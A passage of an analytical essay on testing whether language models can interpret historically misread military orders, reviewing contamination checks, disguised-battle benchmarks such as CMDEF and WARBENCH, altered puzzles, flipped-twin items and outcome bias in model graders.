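Accounts of the earlier orders could have been in both models' training data, so the designer treats the 30-point gap on those orders as the general difference in skill. Only the modern model's training data could have included accounts of the later orders, where the gap is 46 points. The designer therefore estimates that the modern model gained 16 points from remembering the later orders. The modern model's scores alone, 78% and 80%, would not have shown this gain.

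With 50 orders on each side, the margin of error on the 16-point difference is about plus or minus 25 points, if the orders are independent of one another. The designer would need roughly 120 orders on each side for a difference of that size to just exceed the margin of error, and the four preceding cases besides Balaclava took a good deal of work to establish. Arunkumar and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. Of their five date-limited models with outcomes on both sides of the cutoff, two did better on outcomes they could have seen and three did worse, and every difference was compatible with zero.

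The subtraction also rests on assumptions, a problem that more orders would not solve. The main assumption is that, without memory, the gap between the models would be the same for both groups of orders. This is doubtful, because the later orders come from a world that is missing from the 1913 model's training text. The model may misinterpret a message about carrier groups, for example, because that text doesn't explain what an aircraft carrier is. The style of the language can also change the gap. Luo and colleagues took a test of common sense about everyday activities and had a modern model rewrite part of it in the prose of around 1800. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The gap between them shrank from 30 points to 14, so the change of style alone moved it by 16 points, as much as the whole effect of memory in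 the invented example.

The subtraction also assumes that memory helps both models equally with the earlier orders. It probably helps the modern model more, because that model was trained on another century of books about Balaclava and retains far more of its training text. If so, part of the 30 points comes from memory rather than skill, and subtracting all 30 makes the estimate too low. Leaks into the 1913 model's training data would also make the estimate too low, by raising its score on the later orders. But those orders describe a world unfamiliar to the 1913 model, which makes the estimate too high, and the table doesn't show which error is larger.

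A designer can reduce some of these problems by explaining unfamiliar equipment in the packet and rewriting all the orders in similar plain language, though the modern model might still recognise the rewritten orders. Adding obscure orders from both periods would also help. If the gap also grew by 16 points for those, memory of famous cases could hardly explain it.

Better-matched models would help most. *Chronologic* includes results for Talkie web 13B, apparently a version of Talkie-1930 trained on web pages. The two have the same number of parameters, so comparing them would be fairer than comparing Talkie-1930 with GPT-5.5, though web pages differ from old books in more than their date. Luo and colleagues also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A pair from that family could help separate memory of how a battle ended from memory of what historians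 later wrote about it, which modern models mix together. The training data for a 1946 version could include newspaper reports that the Americans won at Leyte Gulf, but very little of the historians' long argument about what Halsey meant.

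## Benchmarks built from disguised battles

Another way to deal with contamination is to rewrite a historical case so that a model does not recognise it. In 2026 two groups of researchers published benchmarks that do this with whole battles. Neither benchmark contains a misread order, but they are the closest precedents for a test that would. Both groups tried to check that their disguises worked.

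### Ten scenarios from a wargame company

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) tests how well models trace causes and effects in a battle. Its benchmark, CMDEF, uses ten scenarios from GHQ, a company that makes wargame miniatures and writes rules for them.

The researchers removed dates and the names of countries, commanders, units and places. They replaced equipment names with generic types, so an M4 Sherman became a "Medium Tank", but kept the force ratio, terrain and victory conditions. They also gave each scenario a deliberately misleading title. "Black Monday", about the German counterattack on the Allied beachhead at Salerno in September 1943, became "Operation Granite Passage".

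They then asked three models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) whether each disguised scenario resembled a historical battle. No model named any of the ten battles. Doumanas and colleagues concluded that the models' later answers came from reasoning about the scenarios and not from memory.

Each model answered six prompts per scenario. It assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, wrote a debate among advisers, adapted a plan to a setback such as a supply failure, explained the result and criticised its own reasoning. Six officers answered the same questions: two second lieutenants just out of military academy, two captains with about 15 years of service, and two colonels with more than 32.

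### How the answers earned marks

The scoring key for each scenario was a list of about 30 facts, such as which objectives one side captured, when reserves went in and how the terrain affected the result. Two annotators marked which facts each answer stated, without knowing whether a model or an officer had written it.

On Salerno, o3 stated 26 of the 30 listed facts and made three claims that contradicted the record. Its precision, the share of its counted claims that were right, was 26/29, or 0.90. Its recall, the share of the listed facts it stated, was 26/30, or 0.87. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect answer, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), giving 0.88. The table gives averages over the ten scenarios.

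| Participant | F1 | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Captains | 0.893 and 0.860 | 81 and 105 minutes |
| Colonels | 0.882 and 0.876 | about an hour |
| Second lieutenants | 0.849 and 0.847 | over two and a half hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 | 55 seconds |
| o3 | 0.865 | about two and a half minutes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 | just under three minutes |

The best two models did about as well as the officers, but it is less clear what ability their scores reflect. All nine participants picked the right winner in all ten scenarios, whereas Fischhoff's students were far from certain that the British would beat the Gurkhas when nobody had told them the result. The CMDEF participants also stated most of the facts about battles they supposedly could not identify, even though the annotators gave no credit for vague or partial matches. Most likely, the scenario texts revealed much of the answer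 key. If so, a high F1 score mostly shows that a participant read the scenario carefully.

The officers scored about the same as the models, presumably without recognising the battles, so a model did not need memory to reach 0.87. Doumanas and colleagues do not report asking the officers whether they recognised anything. Still, the officers' scores weaken the case that the models relied on memory, and are arguably better evidence against it than the models' failure to name the battles.

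Using historical results in the answer key also introduces outcome bias. A colonel who correctly reasons that the attackers should break through would lose marks if they failed in the real battle only because a messenger got lost.

### The fifth of five runs

Doumanas and colleagues ran each model through every scenario five times, in a fresh session each time, and scored only the fifth run. They say that they made this choice before the experiments because earlier trials had suggested that later runs were more stable, but elsewhere they say that they selected the fifth run because its reasoning was consistently the most complete. An earlier preprint of the article, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), gives the second reason and attributes the improvement to "reinforcement effects" from repeating the same steps.

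But a model that starts each run afresh cannot learn from earlier ones, so the fifth run should be the best only about a fifth of the time. If the researchers chose the fifth run after reading all five, they compared each model's best attempt with each officer's only attempt. Choosing it in advance would not have biased the comparison, but then it is hard to see why the fifth runs would be consistently better.

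### Battles that nobody fought

Some of the ten battles never took place, which is a more basic problem with the recognition check. The table sorts the battles by what the article says about each scenario and by the general historical record.

| Scenario | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| The North German Plain, 1977 | No. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought each other |
| Saving Marshal Tito, 1969 | No. Soviet troops never invaded Tito's Yugoslavia |
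| Black, White and Red, Balkans, 1982 | No. There was no war in the Balkans that year |
| Black Monday, 1943 | Yes, at Salerno |
| Barents Sea, 1942 | Yes |
| Throw at Stonne, 1940 | Yes, in France |
| Horn of Africa Flashpoint, 1982 | Unclear. Ethiopia and Somalia did fight on their border that year |
| Honey Ridge, 1863 | Unclear. No well-known battle of the American Civil War has this name |
| Sahara, 1996 | Unclear, but probably invented |
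| Between Two Fires, sub-Saharan Africa, 2005 | Unclear, but probably invented |

GHQ's *Scenarios* page lists "Black Monday" under Italy and "Throw at Stonne" under France, which supports two of these entries. The article's own list puts "Black Monday" in the mountains of Central Europe, but its results section correctly places it at Salerno.

The 1977 scenario was not based on a historical battle, so a model that failed to name one was correct. Only the scenarios based on real battles can test whether the disguise worked. If there were three of these, the three models made nine relevant attempts, not thirty. Even if the attempts were independent, no successes in nine would be compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 28%.

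The source of the answer key is also unclear for the invented battles. Doumanas and colleagues drew their facts from GHQ's wargame material and from historical sources, but no historical source records a winner for the invented 1977 battle on the North German Plain. The winner that all nine participants correctly identified must have come from the wargame material or from the researchers.

### Failing to name a battle

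Even for the real battles, a model that fails to name the source may still draw on what it remembers. In the article's example of a failed identification, the model compared the Salerno scenario to several major river crossings of the Second World War. Recognizing the correct war could be enough to suggest how German counterattacks against Allied landings usually ended.

The misleading titles make the result harder to interpret, because they may have steered the models towards wrong names without making them any less likely to use what they remembered. The disguised texts also kept some details from the game, such as a requirement to move half a force off the map by turn 15. (The article is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed the turns.) GHQ's scenarios are free to download, so a model may have trained on that wording. It could then remember parts of the game without knowing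 which battle it was based on.

Two additions would have made the check much more informative. The researchers could have included a few lightly disguised famous battles that the models should recognise. If the models had failed to name those too, the question would probably have been a poor way to detect recognition. The researchers could also have run the same scenarios with the real names restored. A clear rise in scores would have shown that memory could help on this test and that the disguise had blocked at least some of that help.

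### WARBENCH and its filters

The second benchmark, *WARBENCH*, appeared in March 2026 and is much larger. Its 136 scenarios come from databases of real conflicts, which avoids the problem of invented wars. For a long war, it uses one local engagement, such as the Handan campaign of 1945 for the Chinese Civil War. It replaces countries with labels such as "Nation A", places with descriptions, and weapons with general categories. It also adds legal dilemmas based on cases collected by the Red Cross.

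They then checked for contamination in two ways. First, they gave models the opening of a scenario, compared the continuations with the historical record, and discarded any scenario that a model continued from memory. This works better than asking a model to name the battle, because a continuation can reveal a remembered outcome even when the model does not identify its source.

The second check was membership inference using the Min-K% score. This score showed a weakness on the Federal Reserve documents, and the method also needs data that companies do not release for their closed models, so the researchers ran it only on open ones. The three highest-scoring models on the benchmark were all closed, so they received only the first check.

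Discarding remembered cases makes sense for a benchmark that can choose from hundreds of conflicts. With misread orders, it would probably eliminate Balaclava and perhaps most of the other famous cases. The researchers do not say how many scenarios they discarded, which would have shown how often removing the names failed.

### Details that survived the disguise

*WARBENCH* prints one example scenario, which suggests that the battles were sometimes thinly disguised. A rebel coalition has crossed 600 kilometres of desert and broken into a capital in early February. Government troops, drawn mostly from one ethnic minority, are holding the presidential palace, and a neutral country's forces are holding the airport. The prompt mentions the Harmattan, a dusty wind that blows across West Africa and the Sahel. Despite the rule about general categories, it gives the government four T-55 tanks and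 two Mi-24 helicopters.

The researchers say they based the scenario on the 2008 battle of N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. A reader who follows African politics could probably have guessed this, and a large model might too. Recognising the battle would not necessarily help much, because the answer has to deal with a maternity hospital behind the rebels' position. The hospital may well be one of the dilemmas the researchers added, in which case the real commander never faced it and a model would have no historical decision to recall.

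The models' refusals are stronger evidence of a leak. All three closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, although the researchers had removed the names. No model refused any of the 13 post-Soviet scenarios, which the researchers describe as equally violent. They attribute the difference to company policies on sensitive current conflicts. If they are right, the disguise failed for the Arab–Israeli scenarios, because such a policy can only take effect if the model, or a filter in front of it, recognizes the conflict.

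Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 11 of the 136 scenarios (8.1%). The paper does not state how many concerned the Arab–Israeli conflict, but if there were only three, 11 random refusals would include all three about once in 2,500 tries. The absence of refusals for the post-Soviet scenarios is weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 scenarios, the most of any model, but 25 random refusals would still miss all 13 post-Soviet scenarios about 6% of the time.

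The Arab–Israeli scenarios may have had something else in common that set off refusals, such as fighting around holy places or in crowded towns. The models may also have identified the conflict without identifying the specific battle or how it ended. The researchers could check whether the refusals mention Israel, and ask the same models to name the conflict. They could also move one scenario to an invented region, keep the fighting the same and see whether the refusals stop.

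For a test built on old orders, this suggests a cheap extra check. A designer should look at how a model behaves, including what it refuses or treats with unusual caution, as well as whether it can supply a name. (Refusals over the Crimean War are presumably rare, so this would be more useful for recent cases.)

### Scores from a panel of contestants

*WARBENCH* scores decision quality from 0 to 1, with marks for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing actions and protecting one's own troops. Legal compliance is the share of legal tests that a model's answers passed. The overall quality scores below are averages of the published scores for each terrain, weighted by the number of scenarios.

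| Model | Decision quality | Legal compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models | 0.17 to 0.22 | 31.0% to 38.5% | 0.7% to 1.5% |

There is no score for human officers, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.84 is good. The scoring does avoid one of CMDEF's faults, because graders used checklists written by experts in military law instead of comparing answers with what happened in the real engagement.

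The graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were also being tested. The researchers averaged their marks for decision quality and took a majority vote on legal questions. In a trial on 27 scenarios, the graders agreed with human experts on 85% to 93% of legal judgements when they had the checklist, and on 67% to 78% without it. This is reassuring about the legal marks, but the trial did not cover decision quality. The first- and second-placed models both graded their own work. This may not have mattered much, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came close behind them without being a grader, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was a grader and came fourth.

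*WARBENCH* states that the researchers tested all nine models in January and February 2026, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a table of AI models, gives 5 March 2026 as the release date of GPT-5.4 Pro. The researchers may have had early access, which they do not mention, or they may have given the wrong dates or the wrong model. The discrepancy is a reason to treat the scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, which was also a grader, with some caution, though it does not affect the disguise.

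### A stated objective instead of an order

Neither benchmark tests how a model interprets an order, because neither includes a message whose meaning the model must work out. In CMDEF the model is a neutral analyst who can see both sides' plans and victory conditions. In the Chad scenario the model commands the government troops and is told in the prompt to secure a supply route. A model's score on either benchmark would therefore not show whether it could have understood Raglan.

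One part of *WARBENCH* comes close to the situation at Chickamauga, where the order Wood received conflicted with what he could see. The test replaces some of the facts in each scenario with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% of the facts affected, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. When facts were missing, they often resorted to comparing troop numbers instead of asking for clarification. A model that behaves this way might well follow Rosecrans's order and overlook Brannan's division. However, the sample prompt demands a detailed plan, which does little to encourage a model to stop and ask.

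The published sample answer also contains an order, though a forged one. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed to imitate a rebel leader on the radio and warn his men that government helicopters were taking off, so that they would pull their heavy guns off a roof. The researchers point out that the rebels would know helicopters could not attack in a severe dust storm, which the model had mentioned itself. The model wrote the order without considering what its recipients could see, much as Raglan seems to have done. The scenario was not designed to test this, and one answer proves little, but it suggests that researchers could also ask models to write orders and predict how someone else will read them.

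The disguises would be harder to apply to a misread order. Calling a Sherman a "Medium Tank" leaves the tactical problem much as it was. With the Balaclava order, the model has to interpret the same wording that identifies the battle. If the designer keeps "prevent the enemy carrying away the guns", a model may recognise the order from that phrase alone. Changing it to "stop them removing our artillery" hides the source but also reveals whose guns they are.

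## Altering a familiar case: how to disguise or rebuild an order

CMDEF and *WARBENCH* changed the names in a battle but kept most of its facts. Other researchers have kept the familiar wording of puzzles, riddles and ethics cases but changed a fact so that the well-known answer is wrong, then counted how often a model gives that answer anyway. This can reveal memorization that a recognition check misses.

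### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

In one early example, Ullman (2023) altered a psychological test of whether someone understands false beliefs. In the original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 could pass the original test but often failed to recognise that the character now knew what was in the bag. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and added irrelevant information, and the scores of common models fell.

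Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe that experiment in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* and report one of their own that is closer to what a test of orders needs. They took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one as little as possible to make it trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

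For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet. If a model fails the trivial chameleon puzzle but solves the football one, it probably failed because the chameleon puzzle resembles the famous one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

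| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting, but o1 still got only 59% of the supposedly obvious puzzles right. It may have recognised some of the famous puzzles even in disguise, or some of the new versions may have been harder than they looked.

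Checking only final answers would have hidden part of the problem. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but its solution reused the method of the old proof and missed that two of the colours could pair off. Annotators found material from the original puzzles in 38 of its 97 solutions to the trivial puzzles, and six of those 38 still reached the right answer. This is a good reason to ask a model which words in the order support its reading.

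The effect hasn't disappeared in newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine of them on riddles with the trick removed. They still looked for a clever answer in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted, but each of the others looked for a trick more than a third of the time.

The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle. Greater memorisation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. A model that started with a 50% chance on both would move to 59% on the real riddle and 43% on the altered one. If the same holds for orders, Balaclava's fame should help a model with the real case and hurt it on a version with a different answer.

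*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and separately counts answers that would be correct under the ordinary rules. Even larger models such as Qwen 32B gave these answers more often than chance would explain. A test of altered orders should separately count wrong answers that match the historical one, because they suggest, unlike other errors, that the model is recalling the original case.

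### Medical cases and newer models

Soffer and colleagues (2025) altered well-known cases in medical ethics. In one, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work. The researchers also altered an old riddle in which an injured boy's surgeon turns out to be his mother. Their version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

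The transfusion case closely resembles a misread order, because the models applied the usual moral to a situation it no longer fit. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to an extract from the paper in Mind Matters (2025). Mount Sinai gives examples but no error rates, so it is hard to say how common the mistake was.

More recent results are better. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong response. In one, a patient on blood thinners becomes less alert, which would normally call for a head scan to check for bleeding. But the patient has anencephaly, which the researchers treat as the absence of a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible and the right response is to gather more information. Five physicians averaged 66%. Claude 4.1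 Opus scored 75%, and three other models that reason step by step before answering did about as well as the physicians.

The apparent progress may be partly due to some models having seen the answers in training, since the researchers had already used the questions in a study published in 2025. An altered Balaclava would also test whether a model can resist a particular story, rather than the general habit these questions test. Just over half of the questions offered the option of seeking more data. If that option was usually right, a model could have gained marks by choosing it whenever it appeared, much as a model that queries every order would do well on a test made only of misread orders.

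*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on a set of stories about what characters mean and believe, but is more cautious about the famous Sally-Anne test of false belief. The researchers had changed the test's story but kept its structure, so a model might still have found the answer because the test was familiar. A model might likewise recognize a historical order that has only been moved to a new setting.

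### Recognising people in anonymised texts

A disguise also has to hold when a model is trying to identify the original order. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether models could identify people in anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Across 7,673 rulings, only two small models trained on legal texts and news identified anyone, and between them they identified one person. GPT-4, tested on 50 promising cases, declined to guess.

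GPT-4 was much better at identifying people who had a Wikipedia page. The researchers removed the name from each biography and gave the models the first 1,000 characters. For 71% of the biographies, at least one of GPT-4's five guesses contained part of the right name. Balaclava is much more like a Wikipedia biography than an obscure court case, and current models presumably know more than GPT-4 did.

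Rewording a text did little to stop models from identifying the person it described. On average, five other models succeeded 35% of the time with the original text and 33% with a paraphrase of the same length. When the paraphrase instead had the same number of sentences as the original, the rate fell from 33% to 28%, but the paraphrased sentences were shorter and may have lost information. Most models also did better with more text, up to about 2,000 characters, so a long information packet gives a model more chances to recognise the case.

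Outside documents made a bigger difference. For seven rulings that people had traced by hand, the researchers let GPT-4 use a collection of news articles that included the relevant ones. It identified five of the seven defendants, though it gave the full name of only one. A model tested on disguised orders should therefore have no access to a search engine.

A single leftover detail can be enough to identify a disguised case. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention earlier work that identified companies in Swiss rulings without a language model, by matching project numbers to a public database. Similarly, a designer who renames Raglan but keeps four orders, a charge at ten past eleven and six-pounder guns may have left enough detail to identify the battle.

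### Five ways to change an order

A disguised item is a historical case rewritten to keep a model from recognizing it. The designer can change only the names, as in the benchmarks built from battles, or change more of the source.

Renaming is attractive because it hides the people and places while leaving the rest of the case almost intact. But the famous wording and the sequence of events remain, so the case may still be recognizable. The designer can test the disguise by asking models to identify the source, with a few thinly disguised cases mixed in.

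Changing the era hides more of the original case. The Light Brigade could become a tank squadron in 1943, and Raglan's hurried prose could become a signal in the style of that war. But a tank squadron has a radio, so its commander could ask which guns the general meant. The designer then has to write in a broken radio, and after two or three such fixes the story may start to look contrived. Someone who knows the later period should list the recipient's options, which should match Lucan's.

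Moving the order to another activity, such as firefighting, also hides the war. But it removes the enemy and the military duty to obey, so the original answer key for what the recipient should do no longer applies. The designer can check that the two versions are about equally hard by giving each to a separate group of people who know neither story. If half of the first group picks the wrong guns and hardly anyone in the second makes the matching mistake, the rewrite has given the answer away.

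The designer can keep the real wording of an obscure order from an archive, because hardly anyone has written about it. But if the order led to no inquiry, there may be no record of what its sender meant. The designer should test whether models can complete the order's text or recall its outcome, and should have two historians independently work out the sender's meaning from the documents.

The last method is to stage a new order. The author writes down the intent before sending the order, which is stricter than Shattuck's procedure, where commanders gave their expected responses only after reading the situation reports. No model can have memorized the order if the designer keeps it private. However, the author knows that nobody will die, and an author who tries to be ambiguous will write a puzzle instead of a realistic order. It might be better to have many officers write hurried orders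 to people who can't see what the officers see, and keep the orders that readers disagree about. These orders would not show how often a model misreads orders in general, because the selection would remove most ordinary ones.

For a famous case, I expect changing the activity to be the most useful of these methods, because it keeps the structure of the misunderstanding but removes most of the words a model could recognise.

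### Stopping before the outcome

Whichever version the designer uses, the story has to stop before the recipient acts. Military teachers already use a format that does this, the decision-forcing case. In the Belfer Center's *A Martial Approach to Applied History* (2026), Patrick Holland, a US military officer, describes these cases as widely used. The teacher puts students in the position of the historical decision maker, and they have to choose what to do before they learn what happened.

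The format keeps the ending out of the prompt but not out of a model's training data, so a test for models also needs to disguise the case. The test can leave out the last part of the lesson, in which the class hears the outcome, because anyone marking the answers is better off not knowing it.

The point where a story stops can be a clue. A story that breaks off just as a messenger hands over a note suggests that the note will cause trouble. Some controls should therefore stop at the same kind of moment, but with a note that means what it seems to mean.

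### The Balaclava order in a flood

Suppose a river has flooded a town. The controller of the rescue crews is watching from a water tower, and a crew leader is waiting in a street below. A volunteer arrives by bicycle with this note:

> Crews to move quickly to the front, follow the water and try to stop it washing away the pumps. Boat team may go with you. County crew is on your left. Urgent.

The table shows what each part of the new story replaces.

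| Balaclava | Flood |
|---|---|
| Raglan on the high ground | The controller on the water tower |
| Lucan in the valley | The crew leader in the street |
| Captured guns that Lucan could not see | Two portable pumps on the embankment, behind a row of houses |
| The Russian battery in plain view | The pumping station in plain view, at the end of a flooded road |
| "Carrying away the guns" | "Washing away the pumps" |
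| The earlier order to recover the heights | An earlier order to retake the embankment if there is a chance |
| Nolan's gesture | The volunteer's gesture down the flooded road |

The crew leader learns from the packet that the night crew left the portable pumps on the embankment when the water rose, that the station's own pumps weigh several tons and sit in a concrete floor, and that the water around the station is deep and may hide live cables. The controller meant the portable pumps, as the word "washing" indicates, because a flood can submerge a heavy pump in a concrete floor but will hardly wash it away.

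The designer asks the model the same two questions as for Balaclava: what it would send and which pumps it took the note to mean. The volunteer then points down the road and says, "Down there. You can see the water from here," and the designer repeats both questions. As with Nolan, the gesture is misleading, but it comes from someone who has just spoken to the controller.

In this version a river replaces the enemy, so the crew leader can't reason about what an enemy would want with the pumps. Rescue crews are also freer to refuse a dangerous instruction than Lucan was. The packet could include a rule that a messenger speaks with the controller's authority, but a reader may still find it natural to question the note. The item is therefore better for testing which pumps the model thinks the controller meant than for testing whether it thinks Lucan should have obeyed.

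### The flipped twin

A flipped twin is a copy of an item with one fact changed so that a different reading of the same order becomes right. In the flood case, the designer can change where the night crew left the portable pumps. In the twin, the pumps stand loose in the yard of the pumping station, behind a wall that hides them from the street. The note and the earlier order about the embankment are unchanged. But the pumps that the water might wash away are now at the station, so the volunteer's gesture is correct.

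A model can answer the two items in four ways.

| Original | Twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Embankment (right) | Station (right) | The model used the fact that changed |
| Embankment (right) | Embankment (wrong) | It remembered the historical answer, or prefers the less obvious target |
| Station (wrong) | Station (right) | It chose the target in plain view both times |
| Station (wrong) | Embankment (wrong) | It misunderstood the packet, or guessed |

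The first two models would get the same mark on a test with only the original item. The first may also remember Balaclava, but it can't have got its answer to the twin from memory. The third model makes the mistake usually attributed to Lucan, and it would have passed a test with only the twin.

One pair is little evidence, because a model that guesses between two targets will get both answers right a quarter of the time. With five independent pairs, it would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. The pairs should come from different orders, since asking about the same order five times mostly shows whether the model is consistent.

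It is harder to interpret a model that answers "embankment" twice. Models have strong habits that have nothing to do with remembering a particular case, as *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) shows. Its researchers removed clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, including the published one. Pairs of models settled on the same default solution in 119 of 144 comparisons, but it was the published solution in only 39 of those. None of the three models chose the published solution noticeably more often than their general habits predicted. (The researchers didn't know whether the models had trained on the puzzles, so this does not show that memory has no effect.)

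To test whether a model's mistake comes from memory or habit, the designer can write the same pair with the real names. The altered Balaclava item would state that the Russians had already dragged the captured guns to the far end of the valley, which is roughly what Lucan later claimed to have believed. If a model keeps sending the cavalry to the heights in this version but handles both flood items correctly, it is probably repeating the history. If it makes the same mistake in both settings, a habit is more likely, although the model may have recognised Balaclava in the flood version.

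The designer should not warn the model that a fact has changed. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of 215 pairs of simple problems and altered versions, tried such warnings as a remedy. They may make sense for someone who wants a better answer, but in a test they point the model to the change.

The twins need checking too. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gave Gemini original mathematics problems, edited versions and paraphrases to confirm that the edits changed the answer and the paraphrases did not. For orders, people who don't know the source would be better judges than a model, which might answer from the memory that the twin is meant to expose. If most of these readers still choose the embankment, the changed fact is too weak or the scoring key is wrong.

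### Changing the intent and changing the wording

A twin shows whether a model's answer changes when it should. The answer should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, combine these two requirements in one measurement. They ask a model many versions of a question and divide the variation in its answers into three shares, which add up to 1:

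- **Intent sensitivity** is the share that comes from differences in what the user wants.
- **Articulation sensitivity** is the share that comes from different wordings of the same request.
- **Model uncertainty** is what remains when the model answers exactly the same prompt several times.

In an invented version of the flood example, the designer writes two wordings of the original packet and two of the twin, and asks the model about each many times. The model chooses the embankment in 90% and 70% of its answers to the original, and in 30% and 10% of its answers to the twin. If "embankment" counts as 1 and "station" as 0, the average over all four prompts is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25.

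The two items average 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between items is 0.3², or 0.09, which is 36% of the total. Within each item, the two wordings are each 0.1 from their average, which gives a variance of 0.01, or 4%. The remaining 60% is disagreement between the model's answers to identical prompts. This model responds much more to the facts than to the wording, but it is far from reliable.

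Kunievsky and Evans also calculate two summary scores. The first is intent sensitivity divided by the sum of intent and articulation sensitivity, here 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.90. The second, the Intent Comprehension Index, combines that figure with intent sensitivity as an F1 score combines precision and recall, giving 2 × 0.90 × 0.36 ÷ (0.90 + 0.36), or 0.51. A model scores well on the index only if it responds strongly to intent and ignores wording.

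The researchers' own questions asked for rough numerical estimates in transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different intents and 10 wordings of each version, and the researchers requested 25 answers to every prompt. To produce the wordings, they translated each question through a series of languages and back into English, then used GPT-4.1 to discard those whose meaning had changed. They collected about 1.77 million answers from five models.

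In the two smallest models, LLaMA 3B and 8B, intent accounted for about 20% of the variation. In LLaMA 70B and the two Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, it accounted for about 50%. Size was not the only factor, since Gemma 12B came close to LLaMA 70B. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. They scored higher on the overall index, but the small models scored higher on the first summary score, mainly because their answers varied so much at random that neither intent nor wording had much effect. None of the five was a leading commercial model, and Kunievsky and Evans leave newer reasoning models to future work.

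"Intent" also has a narrower meaning here than it does in an army. In one of their examples, the intent of a tax question changes with the questioner's income. The prompt states the new income, so the model has to use a given number rather than work out an unstated purpose. The flipped twin requires a little more, because the model must connect the location of the pumps with the word "washing".

Applying the method to orders requires care, because translating an order through several languages could easily turn "washing away" into "damaging", which would remove the best clue and change the right answer. It would be safer to reword only the packet and the question. For answers with more than two categories, the researchers replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is.

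The method does not check whether the answers are correct. A model that chose the station for the original and the embankment for the twin, with the same percentages reversed, would get the same scores as the one in the example. A model that always answered "embankment" would produce no variation to divide, although this is the pattern that most suggests recall. The designer would have to compare the answers with the scoring key to detect either case.

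## Models as graders: does the ending change the mark?

Answers about a misread order are free text, and reading hundreds of them takes time. *MA-Bench* and *WARBENCH* both used language models as graders. A model that marks answers about Balaclava has almost certainly trained on accounts of how the charge ended, and knowing the outcome may bias its marks, as it may for the historian who writes the scoring key. Some models, like people, judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, and in a few older models this effect was much stronger than in people.

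### Blame after a bad ending

The most direct evidence comes from models that are now long out of date. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated an experiment on legal responsibility with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Each model read about someone whose conduct might cause harm and estimated how likely the harm was. The researchers then revealed whether the harm had happened and asked the model for two probability estimates and for its view of the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

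GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 judged the person more harshly on all six questions when harm followed. The differences ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations, whereas the largest difference in people's judgments was 0.83. Gemini Pro changed only its probability estimates, but it gave just 28 usable answers out of 100.

These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they were. A difference in standard deviations is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and the models' answers were only about half as spread out as people's. A model with the same gap as people would therefore score about 1.5 instead of people's 0.83. The narrower spread accounts for the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest.

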